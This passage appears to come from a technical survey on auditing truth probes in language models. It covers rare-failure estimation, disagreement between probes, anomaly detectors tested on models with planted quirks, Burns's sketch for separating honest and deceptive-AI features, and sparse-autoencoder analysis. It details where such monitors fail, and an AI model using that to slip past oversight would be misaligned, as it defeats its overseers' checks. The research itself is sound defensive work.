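Importance sampling is the oldest of these methods. Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 new statements and makes half of them about infant doses, which normally account for 0.1% of inputs. Dosing statements are then 500 times as common in the test as in normal inputs, so each gets a weight of 1/500. If the probe is wrong on 490 of the 500, they contribute 490/(500 × 1,000) = 0.098% to the estimated error rate, which equals *pq*. The calculation is easy because the auditor already knew which inputs to test. When nobody knows, an algorithm has to find the inputs that cause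 the failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often random inputs would make a model produce a particular token, using tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and the reference values came from about 4.3 billion runs. Their importance sampling methods used gradients to find inputs that favoured the token.

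They compared these with activation extrapolation, which doesn't search for such inputs. The best version splits each activation vector into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so *n* samples yield *n*² artificial vectors. It then counts how many of those would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat plain sampling. Extrapolation could still be useful where a search is hopeless, such as for a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function.

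*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applied another old technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, to the same problem. The method starts with a population of activation vectors and scores each by how close it comes to producing the token. It discards the lowest-scoring vectors, copies the rest, moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current cutoff, and repeats. If a tenth of the vectors survive each round and the token appears after six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

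Parulekar and Liu also changed how researchers score such estimates. The loss that Wu and Hilton used is infinite when a method returns zero, which often happens with very rare events. For a true probability *r* and an estimate *s*, the new loss is

$$\int_r^s (t-r)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant *ε* keeps the loss finite at zero. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's best estimate gives the lowest expected loss. A larger *α* penalises underestimates more. At *α* = 1.5, which penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, multilevel splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. At *α* = 2, extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone auditing for a catastrophic failure might well prefer.

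Other methods estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighted the replies. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that uses only the original model. While the model is writing many replies at once, the method pauses it and groups the unfinished replies by their activations. It then copies replies in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the replies are grouped, but some groupings are less efficient than plain sampling. For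 a toxic continuation with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best groupings were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while grouping by a toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient and random grouping 0.18 times. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the reference values, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues, though each figure comes from only five runs.

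All these methods rely on an automatic check for the failure, which they run on hundreds or thousands of samples. Checking whether a model produced a certain token is trivial, and a trained classifier can score toxicity. A truth probe fails when its verdict is wrong, so checking for failure requires the correct answer. That is available for arithmetic, or for a model with a planted falsehood. On hard questions, the auditor could only substitute another fallible judge, and the method would then estimate how often the probe and the judge disagree. If both are wrong on the same questions, the estimated failure rate will be too low, however many samples are used.

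Multilevel splitting also creates activation vectors that correspond to no actual sentence, so they can't be labelled true or false. It could still estimate how often two probes classify the same vector differently, since the probes need only the vector as input.

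## Searching where candidate features disagree

An auditor can often locate a divergence before spending any labels, by comparing probes with each other. If two probes fit the trusted data equally well but one of them is reversed on infant doses, they will contradict each other on almost every statement about infant doses. This comparison needs no expert, so it can cover far more statements than anyone could label. It works as follows:

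1. Fit several candidate features to statements with trusted labels, and keep those that do about equally well on held-out statements.
2. Fix each candidate's cut-off, and which end of its scale means "true", using the trusted data only.
3. Run the candidates on a large pool of unlabelled statements like those the probe will meet in use.
4. Collect the disagreement region, meaning the statements on which at least two candidates give different verdicts.
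5. Group those statements by subject, format or speaker.
6. Label a few statements in the groups with the most disagreement, and see which candidate is right.

The language model has to process the pool of inputs only once, because all linear probes at a layer can use the same saved activations. In Jayabahu's game, searching for inputs where the probes disagree would have exposed the two probes that both passed validation on ally trials but ranked rival trials in nearly opposite orders.

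The slice discovery algorithms described earlier can group the statements on which the probes disagree, instead of those the probe got wrong. They may again put scattered cases into a misleading group, but the auditor can check for this without labels by collecting new statements that fit the group's description and seeing whether the probes disagree on those too.

### How much the slice stands out

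Take the pool of 100,000 statements with 100 on one reversed subject. A sound probe makes 2% random errors everywhere. A second probe is reversed on the slice and also makes 2% random errors, independently of the first. Outside the slice, they disagree when exactly one of them makes an error, which has a probability of 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92%. Inside it, they disagree when both make a random error or neither does, which has a probability of 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08%. The slice's share of the disagreement region is therefore

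$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9608}{0.001 \times 0.9608 + 0.999 \times 0.0392} \approx 2.4\%.$$

The slice makes up 0.1% of the pool but about 2.4% of the disagreements. An auditor who labels randomly chosen disagreements therefore needs 124 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one statement from the slice, while an auditor who samples from the whole pool needs about 3,000.

Two probes that read the same activations will probably share many of their scattered errors, for instance on ambiguous statements. Shared errors cause no disagreement, so the slice is easier to find than it would be if all the scattered errors were independent. If shared errors make up 1.8% of each probe's verdicts and independent errors only 0.2%, the slice is a fifth of the region where the probes disagree, and labeling 14 random inputs from that region is enough.

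| The two probes | Disagreements outside the slice | Disagreements in the slice | Slice's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reversed, 2% independent errors each | 3,916 | 96 | 2.4% |
| One reversed, only 0.2% independent errors | 399 | 100 | 20% |
| One reversed, compared with a weak probe that makes 10% errors | 11,588 | 88 | 0.8% |
| Both reversed, 2% independent errors each | 3,916 | 4 | 0.1% |

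Grouping the disputed statements by subject helps even more than labelling a random sample of them. If the pool divides into 1,000 known subjects of 100 statements each, two probes with independent errors disagree on about 4 statements in an ordinary subject and 96 in the subject where one probe is reversed, so the auditor can find that subject without labels. Even if the 100 reversed statements are part of a broader subject of 1,000 statements, the probes disagree on 13% of that subject, against 4% elsewhere. The auditor needs labels only to decide which probe is wrong, and a few are enough because exactly one probe is right on each disputed statement.

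A high disagreement rate can also mean that the model lacks information about a subject. Two probes with independent, random outputs would disagree about half the time, while a reversal in one of two otherwise accurate probes pushes the rate towards 100%.

The auditor can also have a person decide whenever the probes differ, without finding out why they differ. In the first row of the table, that would be about 4,000 statements, or 4% of the pool. If each error in the slice counts as 1,000 units of loss and any other error as 1, the reversed probe alone would have a loss of about 100,000 units. The errors on which both probes agree would add up to only about 2,000.

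### Burns's proposal to list the truth-like features

In 2022 Burns, the first author of the paper that introduced CCS, proposed a similar comparison for models that know more than people do. Such a model might represent both what it believes and what a human would say, and CCS could find either. Burns suggested finding all the truth-like features and then working out which one is the model's belief. The plan depends on four hypotheses:

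- The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it are often useful for predicting text, but whether Bill Gates would believe it rarely is.
- A method like CCS can list them, for example by finding one feature and then searching for another that satisfies the same consistency conditions but is uncorrelated with the first.
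- One of them is the model's belief. If a prompt contains hard questions with correct answers, a good predictor should continue with correct answers, so it has a reason to represent which answers are correct.
- Researchers can pick out that feature without labels. Burns expected that one to three yes-or-no facts would settle the choice, and thought that even ten, which distinguish 1,024 features, would be manageable.

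Burns described two ways to tell a feature for the model's belief from a feature for human opinion, one of which uses questions that the model can answer but no human can. The human-opinion feature should give scores near 0.5 on these questions, while the belief feature should give confident scores.

Burns's other proposal is for a model that also represents what a deceptive AI system would say. Researchers who have found both this feature and the honest one, but can't tell which is which, still know that the deceptive system would lie exactly where the two features disagree. Burns supposed that lying deliberately requires keeping track of when to lie. If so, the activations behind the deceptive feature should predict the disagreements better than those behind the honest one. Burns presented this as a rough sketch and did not test it.

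The confidence test can fail because people are often confident and wrong. Someone who sees the doctored video of the vault has no reason to doubt that the diamond is safe, so a feature for human opinion would also give a confident answer there. Burns replied that researchers can choose test questions on which people clearly have no opinion. That would distinguish a feature for human opinion from one for the model's belief. But a feature that follows the model's belief on everything except infant doses would also give confident answers to questions no human can answer, so it would pass the test.

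The test also relies on probes giving middling scores to inputs that have no right answer, but the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested gave political value judgements scores about as extreme as those for maths solutions.

The first hypothesis may fail as well. Suppose a model stores each of 300 facts in its own dimension, with +1 for the fact and −1 for its negation. Any probe whose 300 weights are each +1 or −1 gives opposite outputs for each fact and its negation, so it is perfectly consistent. There are 2³⁰⁰ such probes, or about 10⁹⁰, and 300 of them misclassify exactly one fact and its negation. Real models are unlikely to store facts this way, but they may well have separate directions for groups of facts, and a probe could reverse the labels for any of those groups.

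Most of these combinations may not be features the model itself uses, but the evidence on that is limited. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found directions that work on only one kind of truth, and *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found several mutually perpendicular directions that each change a model's answers about whether statements are true. The latter paper suggests that these directions may correspond to related properties, such as certainty, or to particular subjects. There may be only a few truth-like features, but a search that stops at the first one would miss the others.

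### Producing candidates that differ

The simplest way to get several candidates is to vary how the probes are made, for example by changing the layer, the fitting method or the training subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained linear probes on seven datasets and found that their directions were largely perpendicular. Probes restricted to a few activation dimensions used almost entirely different dimensions for different tasks. Changing the task therefore produces diverse candidates, but many will be poor, and a weak candidate fills the disagreement region with its own errors (see the third row of the table).

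A second language model can also provide a candidate. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the first model's answer, then measures either how low a probability the second model assigns to the answer's words or how uncertain the second model's predictions are. On three benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, this method detected wrong answers better than the first model's uncertainty, which is little use when that model is confidently wrong.

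Repeating the same training with different random starts often isn't enough to find the intended feature. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, showed this on bird photographs. In the training set, every water bird appeared against water and every land bird against land, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the background. When the researchers trained two classifiers independently and used labels to pick the better one, it was right only 36.0% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background.

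Their own method, DivDis, reached 82.4%. It trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads, that each have to fit the labelled data. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on unlabelled photographs in which birds and backgrounds are mixed. The penalty targets dependence because a head that simply reversed another's predictions would still rely on the same feature. The method then ranks the unlabelled items by how far apart the heads' predictions are, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. With four labels, it did better than two standard fine-tuning methods did with 128.

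Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a related method, D-BAT, which trains the classifiers one after the other. The second has to fit the labelled data while contradicting the first on the unlabelled data. If the two give an unlabelled item probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ of being true, the penalty for agreement is

$$-\log\left[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\right].$$

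If both probabilities are 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second falls to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this produces a different feature in a simple case. Two yes-or-no properties, such as colour and shape, both match the label on all the training data, and the first classifier uses colour. If the unlabelled data contain equal numbers of each combination missing from training, the best second classifier uses shape. In an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour indicated the label in training but not in testing, accuracy rose from 12% to 90%.

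The method can fail if the unlabelled data are easy to distinguish from the labelled data. The second classifier can then keep using colour and reverse its predictions on inputs that look unlabelled. A truth probe could do the same if the trusted statements were plain sentences and the unlabelled pool consisted of chat transcripts.

Both methods proved fragile in later tests. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the misleading feature agreed with the truth on the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the two agreed half the time, and D-BAT when they never agreed. At other agreement rates, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points, and for both methods it fell to chance as agreement approached 100%. Using the second-best type of network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points,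 and training more than two classifiers did not help. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate unlabelled set, but the misleading feature and the truth still have to disagree somewhere in the data.

This is a serious problem for detecting narrow failures. A probe reversed on 0.1% of statements agrees with the truth on about 98% of the pool even after random errors, which is close to the level of agreement at which both methods fail. These experiments mostly used images, but the reason for the failure applies to any data, because when two features almost never differ, a diversity penalty has almost no inputs it can use to separate them.

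The auditor could instead apply the penalty to one subject at a time. The reversed probe is wrong about almost all infant doses, so applying the penalty to them alone is the best case for D-BAT. If the activations permit it, a second probe trained to contradict the first on infant doses will be right about them. But the same training on a subject where the first probe is sound would produce a second probe that is wrong. The disagreement therefore shows only that both probes fit the trusted data, and the auditor needs a label from that subject to tell which probe is right. Checking every subject this way would take at least one label per subject.

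Benoit and colleagues prove a stronger limit on diversity. For any set of *n* items, there are 2*n* − 1 classifiers, any two of which agree on at most half of the items and none of which is more than 50% accurate. On 1,000 statements, an auditor could therefore have 1,999 very different candidates without having a good one. The training method also has to favour plausible features.

### How many labels the disagreements require

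Researchers in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which items to have labelled, have studied this question since the 1990s. The CAL algorithm, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who published it in 1994, starts with a set of possible classifiers. It requests labels only for items on which the remaining classifiers disagree and discards every classifier that gets one wrong. It stops when the remaining classifiers disagree on less than a chosen share *ε* of the data. If one of the original classifiers is always right, it is never discarded, so any classifier left at the end is wrong on less than that share.

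The number of labels depends on the disagreement coefficient. Let DIS(*r*) be the set of items on which at least two classifiers with error rates of at most *r* disagree. The coefficient is

$$\Theta = \sup_{r>0} \frac{P(\text{DIS}(r))}{r},$$

which *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes as the share of the data that is still ambiguous among good classifiers, relative to *r*. It is small if good classifiers all make their mistakes in the same places, and large if each makes them somewhere different.

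Hira, Kau and Sorrell (2024), in *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning*, compare the label bounds for random sampling and for CAL. With |*C*| possible classifiers and a permitted failure probability of *δ*, and leaving out constant factors, they are

$$\text{random: } \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{|C|}{\delta}, \qquad \text{CAL: } \Theta \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{|C|\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\delta}.$$

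Suppose there are only two candidates, a perfect probe and one that is reversed on 0.1% of the data. They disagree only on that 0.1%, so *Θ* is 1. With *ε* = 0.1% and *δ* = 5%, the formulas give about 3,700 labels for random sampling and 39 for CAL. In this case, a single label from the disagreement region would be enough to identify the perfect probe.

Now suppose there are 1,000 subjects of equal size, and the candidates are the perfect probe and, for each subject, a probe reversed only on that subject. Every candidate has an error rate of at most 0.1%, but on every input one of them disagrees with the rest, so *Θ* is 1,000. The formula for CAL gives about 82,000 labels, against 9,900 for random sampling, so the bound does not guarantee any saving. Hira and colleagues use essentially this example as the worst case. Ruling out all the faulty candidates requires one label from each subject,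 or 1,000 labels, close to the 1,020 needed to test every subject directly.

The reduction in labeling therefore depends on having few plausible candidates, as Burns hoped. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) discusses the star number, which captures this difficulty. It is the largest number of items for which some classifier has, for each item, a rival that differs from it on that item and none of the others. For a given set of classifiers, it equals the largest possible disagreement coefficient. In the example, the star number is at least 1,000. Hira and colleagues cite a proof that choosing which items to label hardly helps for some linear classifiers, so restricting the candidates to linear probes does not guarantee a reduction either.

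CAL also assumes that one candidate is perfect, so it would discard a sound probe with 2% random errors as soon as the probe got a label wrong. The A² algorithm avoids this by estimating a range for each candidate's error rate and discarding a candidate only if its whole range is above another's. The bound on the number of labels A² needs grows with *Θ*² and with *ν*²/*ε*² + 1, where *ν* is the best candidate's error rate. The corresponding factor for random sampling is 1/*ε*². With *ν* = 2% and *ε* = 0.1%, these factors are 401 and 1,000,000. For *Θ* = 1, A² therefore needs several hundred times fewer labels, even with a further logarithmic factor included. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) explains that active learning is easy when good classifiers disagree on only a small fraction of the data.

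### Combining the candidates into one verdict

An auditor with no labels might hope to combine the candidates instead of choosing between them. Canavan and colleagues tried this with up to 256 probes, using either random directions or the directions along which the activations varied most. They combined the probes in two ways:

- Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time. A probe that agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples gets a weight of 1, and any other probe gets −1, which reverses its verdicts.
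- Easy-data weighting gives more weight to probes that do well on labelled statements about which number is larger. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those statements gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

Canavan and colleagues hoped that even if the most prominent feature was not truth, one of the others would be. This seems to have worked on the political statements, where ensembles of high-variation directions were the only method to follow factual correctness more than political leaning. But the ensembles did not solve the problem of rare malicious commands. Rescaling the probes to give them equal influence reduced accuracy on the maths problems with a professor's opinion. They also trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together, and concluded that both approaches helped only in part.

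Under consensus weighting, if most probes track the professor's opinion, they will outvote a probe that tracks the truth, and the combined score will hide their disagreement, which is the useful evidence. These results therefore provide little evidence of how well an auditor would do by keeping the candidates separate and labelling the inputs on which they disagree. They do suggest that many probes fitted in similar ways will track the same prominent feature.

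### Errors that all the candidates share

If both probes in the example are reversed on infant doses, they disagree there only when one of them makes a random error. Infant doses then account for about 4 of the 3,920 disagreements, or 0.1%, the same as their share of the pool. Examining the disagreements is therefore no more likely to find the fault than examining random statements, and grouping them by subject shows a normal disagreement rate for infant doses. Having a person decide the disputed cases would leave almost all of the reversed verdicts uncorrected.

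Adding candidates helps only if at least one of them is right about the slice. If each had an independent 50% chance of being reversed, all five of a set of five would be reversed about 3% of the time. But candidates trained on the same labels will reproduce the systematic mistakes in those labels, and candidates that read the same model may all detect the same false belief. A probe on a second language model is more independent, though two models trained on similar text can share a misconception.

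Training one candidate to contradict the others on a particular subject can break the agreement between them, but only if someone thinks to choose that subject. An auditor should therefore reserve some labels for statements on which all the candidates agree, starting with the subjects where an error would do the most harm.

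## Using the model's internals to flag and explain divergences

If every candidate probe makes the same mistake about infant doses, comparing the probes won't reveal it. The model's activations on those statements may still differ from its activations on statements the probes classify correctly. An auditor can use such differences to choose individual statements to check, without already knowing whether they are true. Once labels show that the probes are wrong about a subject, the activations can also help explain why.

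### The normal reason for a verdict

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this kind of flagging in 2022 and called it mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) explains it using the imaginary vault again. Researchers start from trusted episodes, in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, and look for the reason the predictor's computation produces that picture. If the predictor simulates physics, the reason might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new episode also shows a diamond, the researchers check whether the same reason explains it. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the old reason does not apply because the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

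The same method could be applied to a truth probe. Suppose statements on trusted subjects score high because they match facts the model has recalled. If a statement about infant doses instead scores high because it is worded cautiously, like a medical leaflet, the method should flag it, even if nobody knows the right dose.

ARC distinguishes this from looking for strange inputs, because only the processing matters. A model may process an ordinary input in an unusual way, or a strange input in the usual way. But nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of the "reason" for a network's output, as ARC acknowledged in 2022. According to the overview *Heuristic explanations*, ARC now aims for a method that predicts a network's outputs by reasoning about the network and is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as sampling.

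Even two clearly different reasons may be hard to tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses Fermat's primality test as an example. To test whether *n* is prime, it picks a random smaller number *a* and checks whether *a*<sup>*n*</sup> leaves remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Primes always pass, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. A number can therefore pass because it is prime or because of a coincidence among its factors. Better tests distinguish the two cases, but ARC saw no obvious way to derive them automatically from Fermat's. ARC knew of no pair of reasons that cannot be distinguished efficiently, but gave only about a 20% chance that a general theorem rules out such pairs in a way that would solve the vault problem. Later proofs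 establish when run-time detection is possible in some formal settings.

### Measuring distance from trusted activations

Practical detectors use statistics instead of reasons. They compute the average *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ* of the activations on trusted statements, and then score a new activation *h* by its Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

The auditor measures a statement's distance from the trusted average, scaling each direction by how much the trusted data vary along it. The auditor flags the statement if its distance is above a cut-off, such as one that only 5% of held-out trusted statements exceed.

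The distance also accounts for correlations between measurements. Suppose the scores of probes at two layers have a correlation of 0.9 on trusted statements. If both scores are two standard deviations above average on a new statement, its distance is 2.1. If one score is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, the distance is 8.9. The detector can therefore flag a disagreement between layers even if neither score is unusual by itself.

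If each activation has 4,096 numbers, *Σ* has an inverse only if there are more than 4,096 trusted statements. Mallen and colleagues avoided this by using one number per layer, the output of a probe at that layer. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only the mean and standard deviation of each dimension, and applies the distance to the change in activations from one layer to the next.

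### Results on models with a planted quirk

In 2023 Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector only to Alice's easy questions, and the best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. These versions were almost perfect on most question sets where the models had clearly learned Bob's mistakes, but scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on science questions. However, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by responding to the missing name.

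Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by using 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for those who answer like Bob. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used only names absent from the trusted prompts. Detection became harder on almost every question set. Detection using the Mahalanobis distance scored an average of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B.

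If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 75% of the anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate. With an AUROC of 0.816, it catches about 35%.

Johnston and colleagues also tried several other detectors. The local outlier factor compares the density of trusted activations around a new activation with the density around its neighbours. An attribution method estimates how much each attention head affects the model's choice between "Yes" and "No". Quantum entropy uses the unlabelled test data as well as the trusted data, and gives extra weight to directions in which the test data vary more. The table gives the AUROC for separating Bob-like from Alice-like prompts, split by whether Bob's answer was right.

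| Detector | Mistral: Bob right | Mistral: Bob wrong | Llama: Bob right | Llama: Bob wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.790 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Attribution, with local outlier factor | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.747 | 0.718 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.766 |

Most of these detectors did slightly worse when Bob was wrong, whereas a detector that responded to false answers would do much better. The detectors may be responding to the Bob-like context, or to a faulty rule that the model follows even when the rule gives the right answer. ARC would count detecting the faulty rule as a success, but in either case an auditor looking for wrong verdicts would get false alarms.

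No detector worked on every task. On arithmetic, the best detectors scored close to 1. On Llama, the detectors averaged only 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on the sentiment of reviews, although the model had learned Bob's behaviour on both. A probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.642 on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and better tests.

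Quantum entropy did best, but Bob-like prompts were common in the test data. If a slice made up one statement in a thousand and its activations lay six standard deviations from the rest in one direction, it would raise the variance in that direction by less than 4%, so quantum entropy would probably miss it.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) mentions MAAD, a benchmark of seven kinds of misaligned behaviour, on which the simple Mahalanobis distance was still the strongest baseline overall. That makes the distance a sensible first choice, but it may not be accurate enough to rely on.

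### Why unusual subjects raise false alarms

The distance measures how unusual an activation is, which may be unrelated to whether the verdict is wrong. *TrustMix* (2026) uses the same measure, without the square root, to estimate how far an input is from the training data. People must be able to label trusted statements with confidence, so the trusted set mostly lacks disputed and obscure subjects. A correct verdict on such a subject can easily have a large distance.

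A better way to compare reasons might not remove all these false alarms. If the vault's system stops a new kind of robbery with a new kind of defence, the diamond is safe for a reason that does not appear in any trusted episode.

In the running example of 100 reversed statements among 100,000, suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Under the bell-curve assumption, it flags about 75 of the reversed statements and 4,995 others, so reversed statements make up 1.5% of the flagged statements. With an AUROC of 0.816 and the same false-alarm rate, they make up 0.7%, which is still seven times their share of the whole collection.

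The detector is more useful for choosing which subjects to test. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 subjects have unusually large average distances, and the reversed subject is one of them. The auditor now corrects for 50 tests instead of 1,000, so the *p*-value limit rises to 0.001. Two wrong verdicts out of two are then enough to flag a subject, since a healthy subject gives that result with a probability of 0.0004. Testing these 50 subjects takes 100 labels, compared with 3,000 for all 1,000, and catches the reversed subject 96% of the time. But if the reversed subject's activations look ordinary, it won't be among the 50 and the auditor won't test it.

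### When the trusted data contain the divergence

ARC's method assumes that the trusted episodes contain no tampering. If they do, the explanation of the trusted data will cover both the safe diamond and the doctored camera, and the method will count later tampering as normal.

The Mahalanobis distance has a similar weakness. Suppose activations for statements about infant doses lie six standard deviations from the rest. Their distance in that direction is 6 if the trusted set contains no such statements, but 2.6 if they make up a tenth of it, because they shift the average and widen the spread. If they make up one in a thousand, the distance is still 5.9, but the auditor has already accepted the trusted verdicts as correct and would probably attribute the distance to the unusual subject. The local outlier factor may not flag new dosing statements even when the trusted group is this small,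 because each would have plenty of similar trusted neighbours.

A divergence can also go unnoticed even when every verdict in the trusted data is correct. A probe that reads expert opinion gives false verdicts only where the experts are wrong. It is still reading expert opinion in those cases, so there is no anomaly in how it reaches the verdict. In the vault example, the human simulator likewise computes what a person would conclude in every episode. ARC's method might still work there because it examines why the predictor's video shows a diamond, and tampering changes the reason.

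### Breaking a probe into features

Once labelled examples confirm that a probe fails on a subject, an auditor can look for the properties it is reading there. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions out of a long list:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Here *d*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the feature is active on this input. Most versions also add a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but allows or encourages only a few features to be active at a time. The resulting features often respond to a recognisable topic or kind of text. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

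A linear probe with weights *w* then splits into

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\, c_i, \qquad c_i = w \cdot d_i.$$

Suppose two features are active on a false statement about infant doses. A feature for false claims has an activation of 2 and a weight *c* of −0.4, so it contributes −0.8. A feature for cautious wording has an activation of 5 and a weight of +0.3, so it contributes +1.5. The total is +0.7, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Without the second contribution, the probe would classify it as false. An auditor can test many such explanations by subtracting contributions, without running the language model again.

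*Believe It or Not* breaks down a truth probe into features and examines the 20 with the largest positive or negative weights. The probe was trained on implanted falsehoods, implanted truths and ordinary facts, 60 subjects in all. Some of the features were ones you would expect in a truth probe. Features for conspiracy theories and for false claims about geography or history had negative weights, and a feature for true/false labels had a positive weight.

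Other features were less obviously about truth. One, with a weight of −0.26, responded to hypothetical questions, such as how long a snail would take to go around the moon. Another, with a weight of +0.34, responded to "normalness", including statistically typical data and membership of a social majority. A feature for cautious or traditional choices had a weight of +0.31. The researchers suggest the model may represent implanted falsehoods somewhat like hypotheticals. They suspect the features for normality reflect the surprised tone of the synthetic documents.

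The ranking used only the weights *c*<sub>i</sub>, so a feature could rank high even if it was rarely active on the statements the probe classified. To explain errors on a particular subject, an auditor should compare each feature's average contribution *f*<sub>i</sub>*c*<sub>i</sub> on that subject with its average on other subjects.

### What a probe reads and what the model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a truth probe uses also affect the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". For the probe, they used the general truth direction proposed by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They took the features from a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features.

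One ranking ordered the features by the size of *c*<sub>i</sub>, and another by how much a small change in the feature would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the rankings were somewhat related, but most of the features that the probe weighted heavily ranked low in their effect on the model's answers.

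Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features from the activations by subtracting their contributions *f*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub>, and let the model continue. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The table shows the results for sets of 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probe weights | 6.1% | 0.164 |
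| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Chosen by probe weight and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Largest effect on the answer for a small change | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

A larger set of 54 features that were high in both rankings flipped 27% of the answers. Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1%, so the model uses something along that direction. But the features with the largest probe weights mostly changed the probe's score and had little effect on the answers. They may still help an auditor explain why the probe is wrong, but they are poor evidence of what the model believes.

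The flips did not make the model more truthful. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips changed the answer from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features that were high in both rankings therefore affected how readily the model answered "True", whether or not that was correct. The main results come from one model and one layer.

Two further checks in the study give reason for caution with this kind of analysis. For a probe that detects cheating in code, the rebuilt activations preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing features flipped about a third of the probe's classifications on the rebuilt activations but hardly any on the original ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text might also lack a feature for a rare subject, so the auditor should first check how much of the probe's score it preserves on inputs about that subject.

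Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic regression probes with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 most important features changed a great deal. With the strongest penalty, only 7% of the features on either top-30 list appeared on both. An explanation of which features a probe uses may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of penalty.

### Finding the cause of an error

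An auditor who has found a faulty subject still has to work out whether the model lacks the knowledge, believes something false, or has the right answer that the probe misses. Three tests help to separate these explanations:

1. Refit the probe with labelled examples from the faulty subject.
2. Test whether the refitted probe transfers to new subjects and wordings.
3. Intervene on the original and refitted directions, and see whether the model's answers change.

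| Explanation | Refitted probe on the faulty subject | Transfer | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Near chance | Works elsewhere, but not on this subject | No consistent effect on answers about this subject |
| The model believes something false | Poor, unless the activations also hold a trace of the right answer | Usually works elsewhere, but not on this subject | Original direction affects answers here as it does elsewhere |
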